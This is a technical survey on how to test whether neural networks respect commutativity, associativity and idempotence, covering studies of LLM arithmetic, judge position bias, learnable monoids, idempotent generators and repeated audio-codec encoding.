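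The network might still get this right by adding the numbers. So Chang and colleagues invented an operator ⊕ that assigns a random symbol to each collection of terms and keeps it the same for every ordering. No calculation leads from the terms to the symbol, and the network can only answer reliably if it treats the new ordering like the one it saw. (Since its outputs lie outside the carrier set, ⊕ is a permutation-invariant function and not a binary operation.)

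A network could also pass by ignoring order, for instance by setting all its position signals to zero. To prevent this, they trained the same network on three operators for which order matters. One returns the leftmost term and another returns the rightmost. The third counts upwards from each term to the next, starting again at 0 after the largest number, and returns how many times it reaches 0. For example, going from 3 to 1 modulo 5, it passes through 4 and 0, so the result is 1.

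With enough training data, the network exceeded 99% test accuracy on all these tasks. Commutativity was the hardest and needed between 10,000 and 20,000 training examples for each operator. With 3,000 examples modulo 7, the network fitted its training data perfectly but did not reach high accuracy on new orderings. There are 46,656 sequences of six nonzero terms modulo 7, so 20,000 examples could cover 43% of them. There are nearly three million such sequences modulo 13, so 20,000 examples cover less than 1% of them, and the network must have generalized.

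The network was no more accurate on + than on ⊕, and Chang and colleagues conclude that it did not calculate the sums. This conclusion may not hold for sums of two terms, which networks often compute by representing the numbers as points on a circle.

The same network also learned the identity element, and needed only about 1,000 examples per operator. Chang and colleagues inserted a 0 into sums whose answers the network had seen in training, and such examples made up a fifth of the training data. None of their test sums contained an unfamiliar element, so the result doesn't contradict the failure in the group-table experiments.

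Transformers sometimes ignore order even when it matters, as Zhang and Li found on long sequences of permutations, and more training may not help. After five million updates on permutations of four objects, one of their transformers could identify the right class of 12 permutations but could only guess which of them was the answer. A test that only swapped inputs and compared answers would give such a network a high score for commutativity, although the target operation is not commutative.

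### Tests on language models

Subtraction is a ready-made control for language models, because swapping the numbers should change the sign of the answer. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter et al., 2025) tested eight pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. One of them, OLMo-2-32B, scored above 99% on addition. On a − b with a smaller than b, only 13.7% of its answers were right, but 96.6% were right if the minus sign was ignored. It therefore mostly computed |a − b|, which is commutative. Its addition results alone would have suggested it had learned that order doesn't matter in addition, but it often ignored order in subtraction too. Nearly all the instruction-trained versions scored above 90% on the same subtraction problems.

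Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, asked models for both A + B and B + A on 50,000 pairs of numbers of up to 20 digits. They report that commutativity failed for up to 20% of pairs and take this as evidence that the models match patterns instead of applying a rule. They count a violation only when the model gets one order right and the other wrong. This leaves out pairs where the model gives two different wrong answers, which also violate commutativity.

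The violation rates should also be compared with a baseline. Qwen2.5-7B was right 83% of the time and had 7,442 violations, or 14.9% of pairs. If its mistakes in the two orders were independent, A + B would be right and B + A wrong in 0.83 × 0.17 = 14.1% of pairs. Including the reverse case would double this to 28.2%. Yan and colleagues describe the count both ways, but under either definition, 14.9% shows little sensitivity to order beyond what the model's error rate would produce.

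Randomness in the model's answers also contributes to the violations. When Yan and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem, Qwen2.5-7B had 3,961 violations that appeared in at least five samples, but only 151 that appeared in all ten.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives clearer evidence that order matters. Sun tested the small model gemma-2-2b on additions with one to eight digits in each number, using 1,000 problems for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. The model tended to do better when the longer number came first, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Independent mistakes would affect both orders equally, so they can't explain a gap this large. The gap also sets a minimum for the violation rate. If a model is right on 80% of problems in one order and 60% in the other, it must give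 different answers for at least 20% of the pairs.

When a language model judges which of two answers is better, swapping the answers should leave its preference unchanged. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, control for randomness by sending the original prompt twice. They take the share of verdicts that change after a swap, subtract the share that change after a repetition, and call the difference the excess. If 12% change after a swap and 9% after a repetition, the excess is 3 percentage points. They report bias only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points.

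Lukassen and colleagues also randomized which answer came first. The original dataset always put the better answer first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked accurate. Swapping the answers changed the verdicts of all eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text, but hardly affected those of the language models of 2026.

### Operations that are commutative by construction

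A designer can also make order irrelevant before training starts, by averaging the numerical outputs of a network f over the two orders, as Ong and Veličković observed:

s(x, y) = (f(x, y) + f(y, x)) / 2.

Swapping x and y only swaps the two terms of the sum, so s is commutative for every choice of weights, including random ones. The architecture therefore guarantees a perfect score regardless of what the network has learned.

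The same argument applies to a network that represents both inputs with one shared set of vectors and adds them before doing anything else. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) therefore gives its networks separate vectors for the left and right inputs. Without them, the networks could not learn a non-commutative group.

Averaging removes the effect of input order even when order matters. If f is subtraction, then s(x, y) = ((x − y) + (y − x)) / 2 = 0 for every pair. Averaging can also destroy associativity. The operation that always returns its left input is associative, but averaging its two orders gives (x + y) / 2, which is not. With the inputs 0, 0 and 4, combining the first two first gives 2, while combining the last two first gives 1.

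The part that averaging removes is useful for testing f itself. It is

d(x, y) = (f(x, y) − f(y, x)) / 2,

and f = s + d. For vector outputs, one can subtract the average output from f and then work out what share of the mean squared length of f comes from d. If both orders of each pair are equally likely, this share is 0% for a commutative operation, about 50% if the outputs for the two orders are unrelated, and 100% for subtraction. For f(x, y) = 2x + y, with x and y drawn independently from the same distribution, it is 10%. Without subtracting the average output, a large constant in f would make almost any network look commutative.

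Evaluators of language models use a similar construction. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether three models gave consistent verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers when the order was swapped. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama3-8B. Random choices between "first", "second" and "tie" would be inconsistent two-thirds of the time, so Llama3-8B must have systematically favoured one position. The researchers then adopted a protocol that asks for a verdict in each order. This is a sensible way to deal with the bias, but the judge itself is still biased, and measuring that bias requires comparing the separate verdicts.

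### Controls and the alternatives they exclude

No single control covers every alternative, and which ones a test needs depends on the claim.

| Control | Alternative it excludes |
|---|---|
| Leave out pairs with x = y | the score includes automatic passes |
| Compare answers from mismatched pairs | the network gives one answer, or a few, to almost everything |
| Compare with the minimum that accuracy guarantees | the score follows from accuracy alone |
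| Measure equal-value consistency while the network still makes mistakes | the answers agree only because the correct results are equal |
| Keep one order of each pair out of training | the network memorized both orders separately |
| Use an operator with arbitrary outputs | the network calculates each answer from the numbers |
| Train or test the same network on non-commutative operations | the network ignores order everywhere |
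| Check the design, and test f without averaging | the architecture guarantees the law for any weights |
| Repeat the same order | the answers vary from run to run |
| Probe for random subsets of the same size | the probe could learn any list of elements |

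## Testing whether the grouping of the inputs matters

Testing commutativity takes two runs of the network for each pair, while testing associativity takes four for each triple, and two of those four use the network's own output as an input. If the elements are symbols, choosing the top-scoring symbol and encoding it again removes small errors before the next run. If they are vectors, the errors carry over, and the output vector may be unlike any input the network received in training.

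This can happen even to a network that trains on its own outputs. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) built a network that reads a string by merging neighbouring symbols, then merging the results, until one vector remains. One task was to recognize correctly matched brackets nested up to six deep. Every stretch of such a string belongs to one of finitely many classes, depending on how it changes the nesting, and each merge has to combine two classes. Many pairs of classes rarely had to be combined in strings of up to 40 symbols, but came up much more often in strings of almost 500. The network was right on 98.5% of longer strings after training on strings of up to 40 symbols, and on all of them after training on strings of up to 60.

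### Comparing the two groupings directly

The direct test applies the definition:

1. Draw fresh triples (x, y, z) from the stated distribution. If the operation is commutative, leave out triples with x = z. They pass automatically, because (x\*y)\*x and x\*(y\*x) then differ only in the order of the inputs. On five elements, they make up a fifth of all triples.
2. Compute both groupings, feeding outputs back in the way the claim specifies.
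3. Count a violation if the two results differ by more than the tolerance.
4. For vectors, also divide the typical distance between the two groupings by the typical distance between the results of unrelated triples.
5. Repeat the test with merged vectors as x, y and z, up to the depth at which the network will use the operation.

The ratio in step 4 stays large even if an operation's outputs are all close enough together to pass a fixed tolerance. The ratio doesn't exclude every trivial case, though. An operation that always returns its left input is associative, so the tester should also check that the result depends on all three elements.

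Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, use a rate of this kind, called the associativity fraction. They study rules for carrying digits in addition and compute the share of triples for which (n + m) + p = n + (m + p). Some carrying rules are not associative. For example, if we carry a 1 only when both digits are at least 5, then 9 + 1 gives 0, so (9 + 1) + 5 = 5, but 9 + (1 + 5) = 9 + 6 = 15. They trained networks on different carrying rules and found that the fraction, like two other measures of a rule's structure, was closely correlated with how well networks learned the rule. But the fraction describes the target rule, and measuring the networks' own violation rates would require running the same test on the sums they output.

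### Comparing trees of different shapes

There are two ways to group three elements, five ways to group four and 9,694,845 ways to group sixteen. Each grouping corresponds to a binary tree whose leaves are the elements. If an operation is associative, all these trees give the same result, because any tree can be turned into any other by regrouping three neighbouring parts at a time. A second test is therefore to combine a long list under several trees and compare the results. Natural choices are a chain from the left, a chain from the right, a balanced tree and a few random trees.

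Comparing only two trees can miss a violation of associativity. For subtraction modulo 5 on the list 1, 1, 1, 1, the balanced tree gives (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 0, and the chain from the right also gives 1 − (1 − (1 − 1)) = 0. The violation shows up when these are compared with the chain from the left, which gives ((1 − 1) − 1) − 1 = 3. When two trees disagree, the tester can change one into the other by regrouping one triple at a time. The first regrouping that changes the result identifies a triple that violates associativity.

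Tests on long lists can also reveal violations that tests on triples miss. Suppose a network should return the smaller of two whole numbers but adds 0.12 every time, so that x\*y = min(x, y) + 0.12, and a decoder rounds the final result. For any three whole numbers, both groupings round to the correct answer, so a direct test that compares only rounded answers misses the violation. But if the list is a 0 followed by fifteen 9s, the grouping changes the rounded answer. In a balanced tree, the 0 goes through four merges and becomes 0.48, which rounds to 0. In a chain from the left, it goes through fifteen merges and becomes 1.8, which rounds to 2.

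*Parallel Broyden Methods for Efficiently Evaluating Nonlinear State Space Models* (2026) compares two standard trees for a hand-designed operation. The paper's method computes all the steps of a recurrent network at once by guessing them and repeatedly correcting the guess. The operation multiplies matrices and compresses each product with a randomized approximation, so it is only approximately associative. The method needed almost the same number of corrections with either tree. That number is what matters for the method, but the similarity is weaker evidence than a direct test of near-associativity, because repeated correction can tolerate differences between the trees.

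### Learnable commutative monoids

The best-known attempt to train an associative operation on vectors is the "learnable commutative monoid" of Ong and Veličković. They wanted an aggregator for graph neural networks that could merge many vectors quickly, so they used a balanced tree instead of a recurrent network. On sets of 200 numbers, one pass through the training data took 79 seconds with a tree and 397 with a recurrent network.

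Their operator averages the output of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard component that merges an input into a running state, over the two input orders, so it is commutative by design. They found no similar construction for associativity that kept the operator flexible, so they encouraged the law by adding a penalty to the training objective:

λ · |x\*(y\*z) − (x\*y)\*z|²,

where λ sets the strength. The triples come from the tree itself. Where four neighbouring branches meet, the penalty compares the two groupings of the first three branches and of the last three. In a training set of 16 numbers, the largest such branches cover four numbers each, so the penalty never applies to more than 12 numbers at a time.

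The main test was to find the second-smallest number in a set. This task shows why the operator has to work on internal vectors instead of answers. The second-smallest numbers of the halves {3, 7} and {5, 9} are 7 and 9, but the correct answer for the whole set is 5. Keeping the two smallest numbers from each half is enough to find it. Merging (3, 7) with (5, 9) means keeping the two smallest of the four numbers, (3, 5), and this operation is associative and commutative. A single number x is represented as (x, ∞), and (∞, ∞) is the identity element. The network wasn't given these pairs, so it had to learn a representation that serves the same purpose.

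Ong and Veličković trained their networks on 65,536 sets of up to 16 whole numbers between 0 and 255, with repeats allowed, and tested them on sets of up to 200. The table gives the share of sets answered correctly, averaged over three training runs.

| Aggregator | Sizes 1 to 16 | Size 32 | Size 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 99.6% | 99.8% | 91.2% |
| Tree, with penalty | 99.7% | 99.7% | 82.2% |
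| Tree, without penalty | 99.7% | 99.2% | 44.3% |
| Best fixed rule (a combination of standard aggregators) | 96.1% | 79.4% | 11.0% |

The paper's discussion gives a different figure, 28.7%, for the tree without the penalty at size 200. By either figure, the tree did far worse than the recurrent network. Always answering 1 would score about the same as the lower figure, since the second-smallest of 200 random numbers in this range is 1 about 28% of the time.

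Without the penalty, accuracy dropped suddenly whenever the size of the set reached a power of two, such as 32, 64 or 128, where the tree gains a level. If the operation were associative, the shape of the tree would not affect the result, so adding a number to a set would amount to merging it into the result for the others. Accuracy could still fall as sets grew, but going from 63 numbers to 64 would matter no more than going from 62 to 63.

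The operation that adds 0.12 at every merge shows how such a drop can arise. With a balanced tree, its error for 16 numbers is 0.48, which is small enough that it always gives the right minimum. For 32 numbers the error is 0.60, and the answer is always wrong. A learned operator could leave a similar trace of the number of levels in its vectors. The layers that turn the final vector into an answer would then learn to handle the depths that occur in training, but would fail on deeper trees.

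With the penalty, accuracy at size 200 rose to 82.2% and the drops at powers of two became noticeably smaller. Ong and Veličković suggest that the penalty keeps the network from fitting itself to trees of one height. They tried values of λ from one ten-millionth to 1 and reported the best, which was 1. The network without the penalty had no comparable setting to tune, so some of the improvement may come from choosing the best λ. Because the best value was also the largest they tried, an even stronger penalty might have worked better.

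These figures measure accuracy, not violation rates. Accuracy depends on the operator, the layers before and after it and the shape of the tree, so we can infer from the drops that grouping probably matters, but not how often or by how much. Even a large difference between groupings could leave the answer unchanged, and a tiny one could make it wrong. Ong and Veličković report that without the penalty, the associativity loss first rose during training and then fell as training accuracy levelled off, but they give no values. The values would be hard to interpret on their own anyway, because halving every vector divides the squared distance by four without making the operation any more associative.

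On a benchmark of six graph problems, the penalty reduced the error on five but made the mean squared error on the sixth about nine times as large. The best operator for that problem may not be associative, or the penalty may have made training harder.

### Inferring associativity from longer inputs

Pert and colleagues also merge vectors in a balanced tree, but their operator is not commutative, since the order of symbols in a string matters. They initialize it close to addition, so that training begins near an associative operation. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the network was 100% accurate on strings of 41 to 500 symbols for 18 of 21 tasks. They take this as evidence that the operator is approximately associative.

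The inference is reasonable, since an operator that depended heavily on the number of levels would probably fail on strings twelve times longer than any in training. But the network always uses the same kind of tree, so the result doesn't show what would happen with another kind. Pert and colleagues suggest that future work check this more directly by sorting the vectors into classes and estimating the table of how the classes combine. This looks feasible, since they report that the vectors cluster by the target's classes. One could then apply the methods for complete tables.

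Their comparison of operators shows that associativity isn't enough to solve a task either. When they replaced the learned merge with plain addition, accuracy on longer strings fell to 32.6% for arithmetic expressions modulo 5, and to 51.9% for the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s switches between the two digits an even number of times. This is probably because addition is also commutative. The answer to the second task depends on whether the first and last digits match, and swapping the first two digits can change that without changing their sum. On two tasks where order doesn't matter, plain addition was 100% accurate.

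The claim could be about the merge alone or about the full step that the tree repeats, in which the network also applies a small layer to the merged vector and rescales it. Addition is associative, but addition followed by another step often isn't (adding and then halving, for example, is averaging). A test of the merge alone could therefore pass even if the full step isn't associative.

For some other tasks, Pert and colleagues add an associativity penalty based on cosine similarity. Because this measure ignores length, the penalty doesn't reward shrinking the vectors, but it also treats two vectors as equal if one is ten times as long as the other. They tested it on ListOps, a set of nested lists of digits with instructions such as "maximum" or "sum modulo 10". The results for lists nested up to three deep, with up to nine items each, were uneven:

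| Strength of penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 65.5% | 65.3% | 75.7% | 66.4% | 76.6% | 67.1% | 76.7% |

Pert and colleagues conclude that encouraging associativity helps, but their runs fall into two groups, near 66% and 76%, with no clear relation to the strength of the penalty. The sweep used a single random seed, so separating the effect of the penalty from chance variation in training would require several runs per strength.

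### Working well under one grouping

A network doesn't need an associative operation if it always groups its inputs in the same way. Averaging two numbers is a simple example. Under a balanced tree, it gives the exact mean of 4, 8 or 16 numbers, in any order. But averaging, as noted earlier, isn't associative, and a chain from the left turns the list 0, 0, 0, 8 into 4 instead of the correct mean, 2. Someone who tested only balanced trees would find perfect accuracy, and shuffling the list would not reveal the problem. (Ong and Veličković shuffled their inputs during training, which encourages the network to ignore order but, as this example shows, need not make it associative.)

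*Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* turns this into a design principle. Computers often calculate running totals in parallel with an algorithm called a scan. The standard version, as *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) explains, requires an operation that is both associative and closed. Prefix-scannable models drop the first requirement and fix the brackets instead. They split the inputs into blocks whose sizes are powers of two, largest first. Seven inputs form blocks of 4, 2 and 1:

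(((x₁\*x₂)\*(x₃\*x₄))\*(x₅\*x₆))\*x₇.

During training, the model computes all such results in parallel. In use, it receives the inputs one at a time and stores one vector per block. When two blocks of equal size appear, it merges them, much as adding 1 to a binary number carries a digit. Both procedures group the inputs in the same way, so they give the same result for any operation, apart from rounding error. The model needs to store only about log₂ n vectors for n inputs.

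The paper's main example uses a small transformer as the operation. It processes two states side by side and keeps only the half of the output that belongs to the second. This design does not force different groupings to give the same result. But after the model was trained to track the running product of permutations of five objects on sequences of 4 to 18 steps, its error rate stayed low beyond 160 steps. A standard transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model designed for parallel training, failed much earlier. The model also predicted English text almost as well as a standard transformer. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 22.45 at the largest block of text it handled as one input, compared with 22.28 for the standard transformer.

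Composing permutations is associative, but the learned operation may not be, because low error requires only good results for the pairs of states that the fixed brackets produce. With seven inputs, the model merges a block of four with a block of two, but never x₁ with the combined result of the other six. A researcher could test merges like the second one by using the trained operation to combine the same sequences in a chain from the right, then comparing the predicted permutations with those from the model's own grouping. The published error rates all come from that grouping, so they could be low whether or not the two sets of predictions match. English text has no known associative target, so good predictions there are no evidence of associativity.

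### A network that outputs associative tables

Associativity can also be a property of a network's output. Balzin and Shminke (2021), in *A Neural Network for Semigroups*, trained a network to complete five-element operation tables with half of the 25 cells erased. For each missing cell, the network gives a probability for each of the five elements. The training objective uses these probabilities to calculate the distributions of (x\*y)\*z and x\*(y\*z), and penalizes any difference between them. The objective doesn't compare the completed table with the original, because half a table can often be completed in several associative ways.

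With this objective, 82% of the completed tables were associative, compared with 58% for an objective that only rewarded recovering the original table. A table counts as associative only if all 125 triples obey the law.

The network takes an incomplete table and returns a complete one. It doesn't combine two elements, so the associative law doesn't apply to it. Each table it returns describes an operation on five elements, and the 82% is the share of those operations that are associative.

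## Testing whether a second application changes anything

Idempotence concerns one element at a time, so testing it takes fewer runs of the network than testing associativity. Checking x\*x = x for a two-input operation takes one run per element. Checking f(f(x)) = f(x) for a map takes two, with the first run's output as the second's input.

### Only the diagonal counts

The law x\*x = x depends only on the diagonal of the operation table. With 113 elements, the diagonal is 113 of the 12,769 cells, so a tester can easily check them all. Random pairs are a poor substitute because a sample of 300 contains fewer than three diagonal pairs on average, and about 7% of such samples contain none. If the elements are real vectors, two vectors drawn independently practically never coincide, so the tester has to use the same vector for both inputs.

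Overall accuracy guarantees very little about idempotence. Suppose the target is the larger of two numbers from 0 to 112, and a network is right whenever the numbers differ but wrong whenever they are equal. It is 99.1% accurate over all pairs, yet it violates x\*x = x for every x. A network can also pass the idempotence test without learning the target. One that always returns its left input is both idempotent and associative.

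### Measuring how far the output moves

A map is idempotent exactly when it leaves each of its own outputs unchanged. On a finite carrier set, one query per element is enough for a complete check. For images, audio and other vectors, the procedure is:

1. Draw inputs x from the stated distribution and compute f(x) and f(f(x)). Return the output in the form the network will receive in use. A saved image, for example, usually has whole-number pixel values.
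2. Measure the one-step error, which is the distance between f(x) and f(f(x)).
3. Keep applying f. After each application, record the distance from the previous output and the distance from f(x).
4. Compare the one-step error with the distance between x and f(x), and with the distance between the outputs for unrelated inputs.
5. Repeat the test on inputs unlike the training data, such as noise or damaged images, and report those results separately.

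Step 3 requires two distances because either one alone can mislead. Small changes to the output in the same direction add up to a large one over many applications. A map that flips the sign of a number changes the output each time but returns to f(x) after every two further applications.

Step 4 rules out two trivial solutions. The identity map returns its input and a constant map always returns the same output, so both are idempotent. The table shows average distances for four maps, with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 10.

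| Map | From x to f(x) | From f(x) to f(f(x)) | Between outputs for two random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Always 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding to the nearest whole number | 0.25 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Multiplying by 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 3 |

Rounding is the only one of the four operations that changes its inputs, can give different outputs for different inputs, and leaves its outputs unchanged when applied again. Multiplying by 0.9 has a one-step error that looks small compared with the spread of its outputs, but the second application moves a number 90% as far as the first.

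A network close to the identity map also gets a low one-step error. If f moves every input, including its own outputs, by at most ε, the one-step error is also at most ε. A nearly lossless audio format may therefore have a small one-step error just because it is accurate.

### How small errors add up

Let δ be the one-step error for some input, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of f, which means that f never makes the distance between two points more than L times as large. Since f(x) and f(f(x)) are δ apart, applying f to both gives points at most Lδ apart. The next application moves the output by at most L²δ, and so on. After k further applications, the output has moved away from f(x) by at most

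δ + Lδ + L²δ + … + L^(k−1)δ = δ(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the sum is kδ. With δ = 0.01 and k = 25, the bound is about 0.98 for L = 1.1, 0.25 for L = 1 and 0.09 for L = 0.9.

Simple maps can reach these bounds. Multiplying an output of 0.1 by either 1.1 or 0.9 moves it by 0.01, but 25 such multiplications take it to 1.08 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. A tester who measured only the size of the first step could not tell these two maps apart at 0.1.

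A value of L below 1 is nevertheless a bad sign. An idempotent map leaves its own outputs unchanged, so it preserves the distance between any two of them. L must therefore be at least 1 unless the map is constant. If L is 0.9 everywhere, repeated application pulls all inputs towards a single point, as multiplying by 0.9 pulls every number towards 0.

L is also hard to determine for a trained network. Comparing pairs of nearby inputs gives only a lower estimate of L, because an untested pair may spread further apart. The bound is therefore most useful when the network's design limits L. Otherwise, it is a reason to run all 25 applications instead of extrapolating from one.

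*Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (Alharthi, Aldarmaki and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar bound for autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the code. If encoding the reconstruction gives a code that differs from the original code by e, and the decoder has Lipschitz constant L, then the one-step error is at most Le. They added a penalty on e to the training objective, trained an image network on one collection of faces and passed faces from another collection through it 30 times. The penalty reduced the mean squared error from 0.0073 to 0.0038. It also reduced the standard deviation across passes of FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real ones, from 1.49 to 0.14. But average FID got slightly worse, rising from 16.33 to 17.27.

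### Networks trained to be idempotent

Shocher, Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Idempotent Generative Network*, used idempotence to train an image generator. The network f should turn random noise z into a realistic image and leave real images x alone. Its training objective has three terms:

- reconstruction, which penalizes any difference between f(x) and x
- idempotence, which penalizes any difference between f(f(z)) and f(z)
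- tightness, which rewards a difference between f(f(z)) and f(z)

The identity map would satisfy the reconstruction and idempotence terms perfectly while returning noise as noise, so the loss also needs the tightness term. Shocher and colleagues keep the tightness and idempotence terms from cancelling out by letting them adjust different applications of f. The idempotence term adjusts only the inner one, which moves f(z) towards points that the network already leaves unchanged. The tightness term adjusts only the outer one, which shrinks the set of unchanged points. The reconstruction term rules out constant maps.

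They trained the method on handwritten digits and small photographs of faces, and present the results as sample images. A second application filled holes in some digits and removed distorted patches from some faces, while a third changed little. They count this as an advantage because users can refine an image by running the network again. But f(f(z)) differed visibly from f(z) in these cases, so the network was not idempotent even on the kind of noise used in training. Berman and colleagues, whose Linearizer is idempotent whenever its inner matrix is, note that these generators are idempotent only around their training data.

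The network also turned grayscale photographs and sketches into plausible faces, although it had seen neither in training. Shocher and colleagues describe this as projection, and they equate idempotent linear maps with orthogonal projections, which send each point to the nearest fixed point. But not every idempotent linear map does this. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y, 0) is idempotent, but it sends (0, 1) to (1, 0), when the nearest fixed point is (0, 0). A claim that a network finds the nearest real image therefore needs a separate test.

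The tightness term makes training unstable, and two follow-ups from 2025 replace it. *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling* (Al-Jaff, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) starts from a short proof that f is idempotent if it leaves all real data unchanged and sends every input to real data. Under those conditions f(z) is real data, so f(f(z)) = f(z). The conditions also exclude the identity map, which fails the second, and constant maps, which fail the first. The training objective rewards both conditions by reconstructing real data and by requiring some generated sample to lie near each training example. In practice, the method also keeps an idempotence term.

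In a test on handwritten digits, the new network's distance score between generated and real images, for which lower is better, fell from 279 after one application to 247 after two. The original method's score rose from 359 to 440. That last score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 194. The score compares whole sets of images, so it could stay the same even if the second application changed every image.

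Both methods performed worse away from the data. Al-Jaff and colleagues trained networks on points along two interlocking half-moon curves. The original method sent some distant points far from either curve. Near the tips of the curves, a small shift in the input could move the output to the other curve, so L is large there. In the digit experiment, the original method restored a damaged 9 as a 3, and the new method restored it as a 4. A network may leave that 4 unchanged however many times it is applied, so idempotence doesn't show that the restoration is right.

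*Score-Based Idempotent Distillation of Diffusion Models* (Zaman, Liu and Chiu, 2025) instead takes guidance from a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in many small steps. Its FID on faces was 23.32, compared with 39 for the original method. Image quality clearly improved, but FID does not measure the one-step error. More passes also improved the images. One of the paper's procedures adds fresh noise between passes, so a changed image there would not count as a violation of idempotence.

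A high idempotence error can signal that an input is unfamiliar. In *IT³* (Durasov, Shocher and colleagues, 2025), a network receives an input x together with either the correct answer or a neutral signal, and learns to return the correct answer in both cases. At test time, it first predicts from x and the neutral signal, then predicts again from x and its own first answer. The idempotence error is the difference between the two predictions. For a network that predicts the aerodynamic performance of wing shapes, this error was much larger on unfamiliar shapes than on training shapes or ordinary test shapes. Measuring it only on ordinary test shapes would therefore have underestimated it for unfamiliar ones.

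Durasov and colleagues then reduce the error by adjusting the network to each new input. They warn that doing this naively could turn the network into the identity map or pull the second prediction towards a wrong first one. To avoid both problems, they use a frozen copy of the network to make the second prediction.

### Encoding speech 25 times

Audio codecs allow a more thorough test, because people compress the same recording many times as they save, edit and share it. A neural audio codec encodes sound as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and decodes the tokens back into sound. Here f is one round of encoding and decoding.

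O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Code Drift*, put speech through 25 such rounds with six families of neural codecs. They used 500 one-second excerpts from each of two speech collections, and 100 excerpts for the conventional codecs MP3 and Opus. They used one score to compare the waveform with the original and another, PESQ, to estimate how similar the two would sound to a listener. They also recorded the token match rate, the share of tokens that stay the same from one encoding to the next.

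The table gives PESQ for VCTK, a collection of speech by 109 people. Higher is better, and a perfect copy scores 4.64.

| Codec | After 1 encoding | After 25 encodings |
|---|---|---|
| DAC, 44.1 kHz | 3.97 | 3.17 |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 4.30 | 1.28 |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 4.04 | 1.32 |
| ESC, 16 kHz | 3.85 | 2.50 |
| EnCodec, 24 kHz | 3.65 | 1.05 |
| EnCodec, 16 kHz speech version | 3.03 | 2.21 |
| Opus, 24 kbit/s | 4.17 | 1.82 |
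| MP3, 24 kbit/s | 3.79 | 1.99 |

The 24 kHz version of DAC has the best score after one encoding and one of the worst after 25. The speech version of EnCodec scores lower than the 24 kHz version of EnCodec after one encoding but much higher after 25. A good score after one encoding therefore does not predict idempotence. The table doesn't show that a higher sample rate helps, since the versions also differ in other ways. For example, the 24 kHz version of DAC uses about three times as many bits per second as the 44.1 kHz version.

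A drop in PESQ proves that the audio changed after the first pass, but a steady PESQ would not prove that it stayed the same, because two different recordings can be equally far from the original. The token match rate is a more direct measure, and it rose over successive rounds for the most stable codecs, DAC and ESC, so their tokens were settling. O'Reilly and colleagues also checked how evenly each codec used its vocabulary to guard against the constant map, since a codec that turned everything into the same few tokens would soon reach a match rate of 100%. DAC and ESC kept using almost as much of their vocabulary as before, whereas vocabulary use declined for two codecs that settled slowly or not at all.

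The match rate compares only consecutive rounds. If a different 1% of tokens changed in each round, the match rate would stay at 99%, but after 25 rounds about a quarter of the tokens would differ from the first encoding. A test of idempotence should also compare each round with the first.

O'Reilly and colleagues then fine-tuned their own version of DAC with three penalties, each on a different stage of encoding. All three made repeated encoding more stable. The most effective one pulled the internal vectors of the second encoding towards the vocabulary entries that the first had selected. For each penalty, they chose the largest weight that preserved audio quality, which was 100 for this one and 10 and 1 for the others. The stage it acted on may therefore not be the only reason it worked best.

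Yi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LILAC*, extended the test to 100 rounds and compared the tokens with those of the first encoding. All 12 codecs they compared changed at least 15% of their tokens in a single round. They also had a speech recognizer transcribe the audio and measured the word error rate against its transcript of the original audio. This rate can exceed 1 because extra words count as errors.

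| Codec | Tokens kept after 1 round | Word error after 1 round | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 80.5% | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.143 |
| Mimi | 32.9% | 0.099 | 0.746 | 1.012 |
| FocalCodec | 10.9% | 0.072 | 0.489 | 1.335 |
| DAC | 1.7% | 0.024 | 0.087 | 1.450 |

Whether DAC looks idempotent depends on whether we compare tokens or words. It replaced almost all its tokens in the first round, but the words were still largely intact after ten rounds and gone by round 100. EnCodec had the most word errors after one round and by far the fewest after 100.

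O'Reilly and colleagues ranked DAC as the most stable codec based on its 44.1 kHz version. Yi and colleagues list DAC at rates of up to 24 kbit/s, which matches the 24 kHz version that did badly in the earlier study. The apparent contradiction between their results is therefore probably due to the different versions.

### Idempotence by construction

Yi and colleagues also built a codec whose tokens cannot drift. An invertible transform turns the sound into two groups of numbers. The encoder rounds the first group to get the tokens and discards the second. The decoder uses a network to predict the discarded numbers from the tokens, then reverses the transform. Encoding the decoded sound discards the predicted numbers and recovers the same tokens.

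A two-number example shows why this works. Let the transform send (a, b) to (a + b, b), and let the encoder keep only a + b, rounded. For (1.3, 2.4), the sum is 3.7 and the token is 4. If the decoder guesses b = 2, it returns (2, 2), which encodes to 4 again. Even if it guesses b = 100, it returns (−96, 100), which also encodes to 4. The token stays the same for every guess, so idempotence is no evidence of sound quality. All 7,457 test recordings kept their exact tokens, and the codec's quality was comparable to that of others with similar bit rates.

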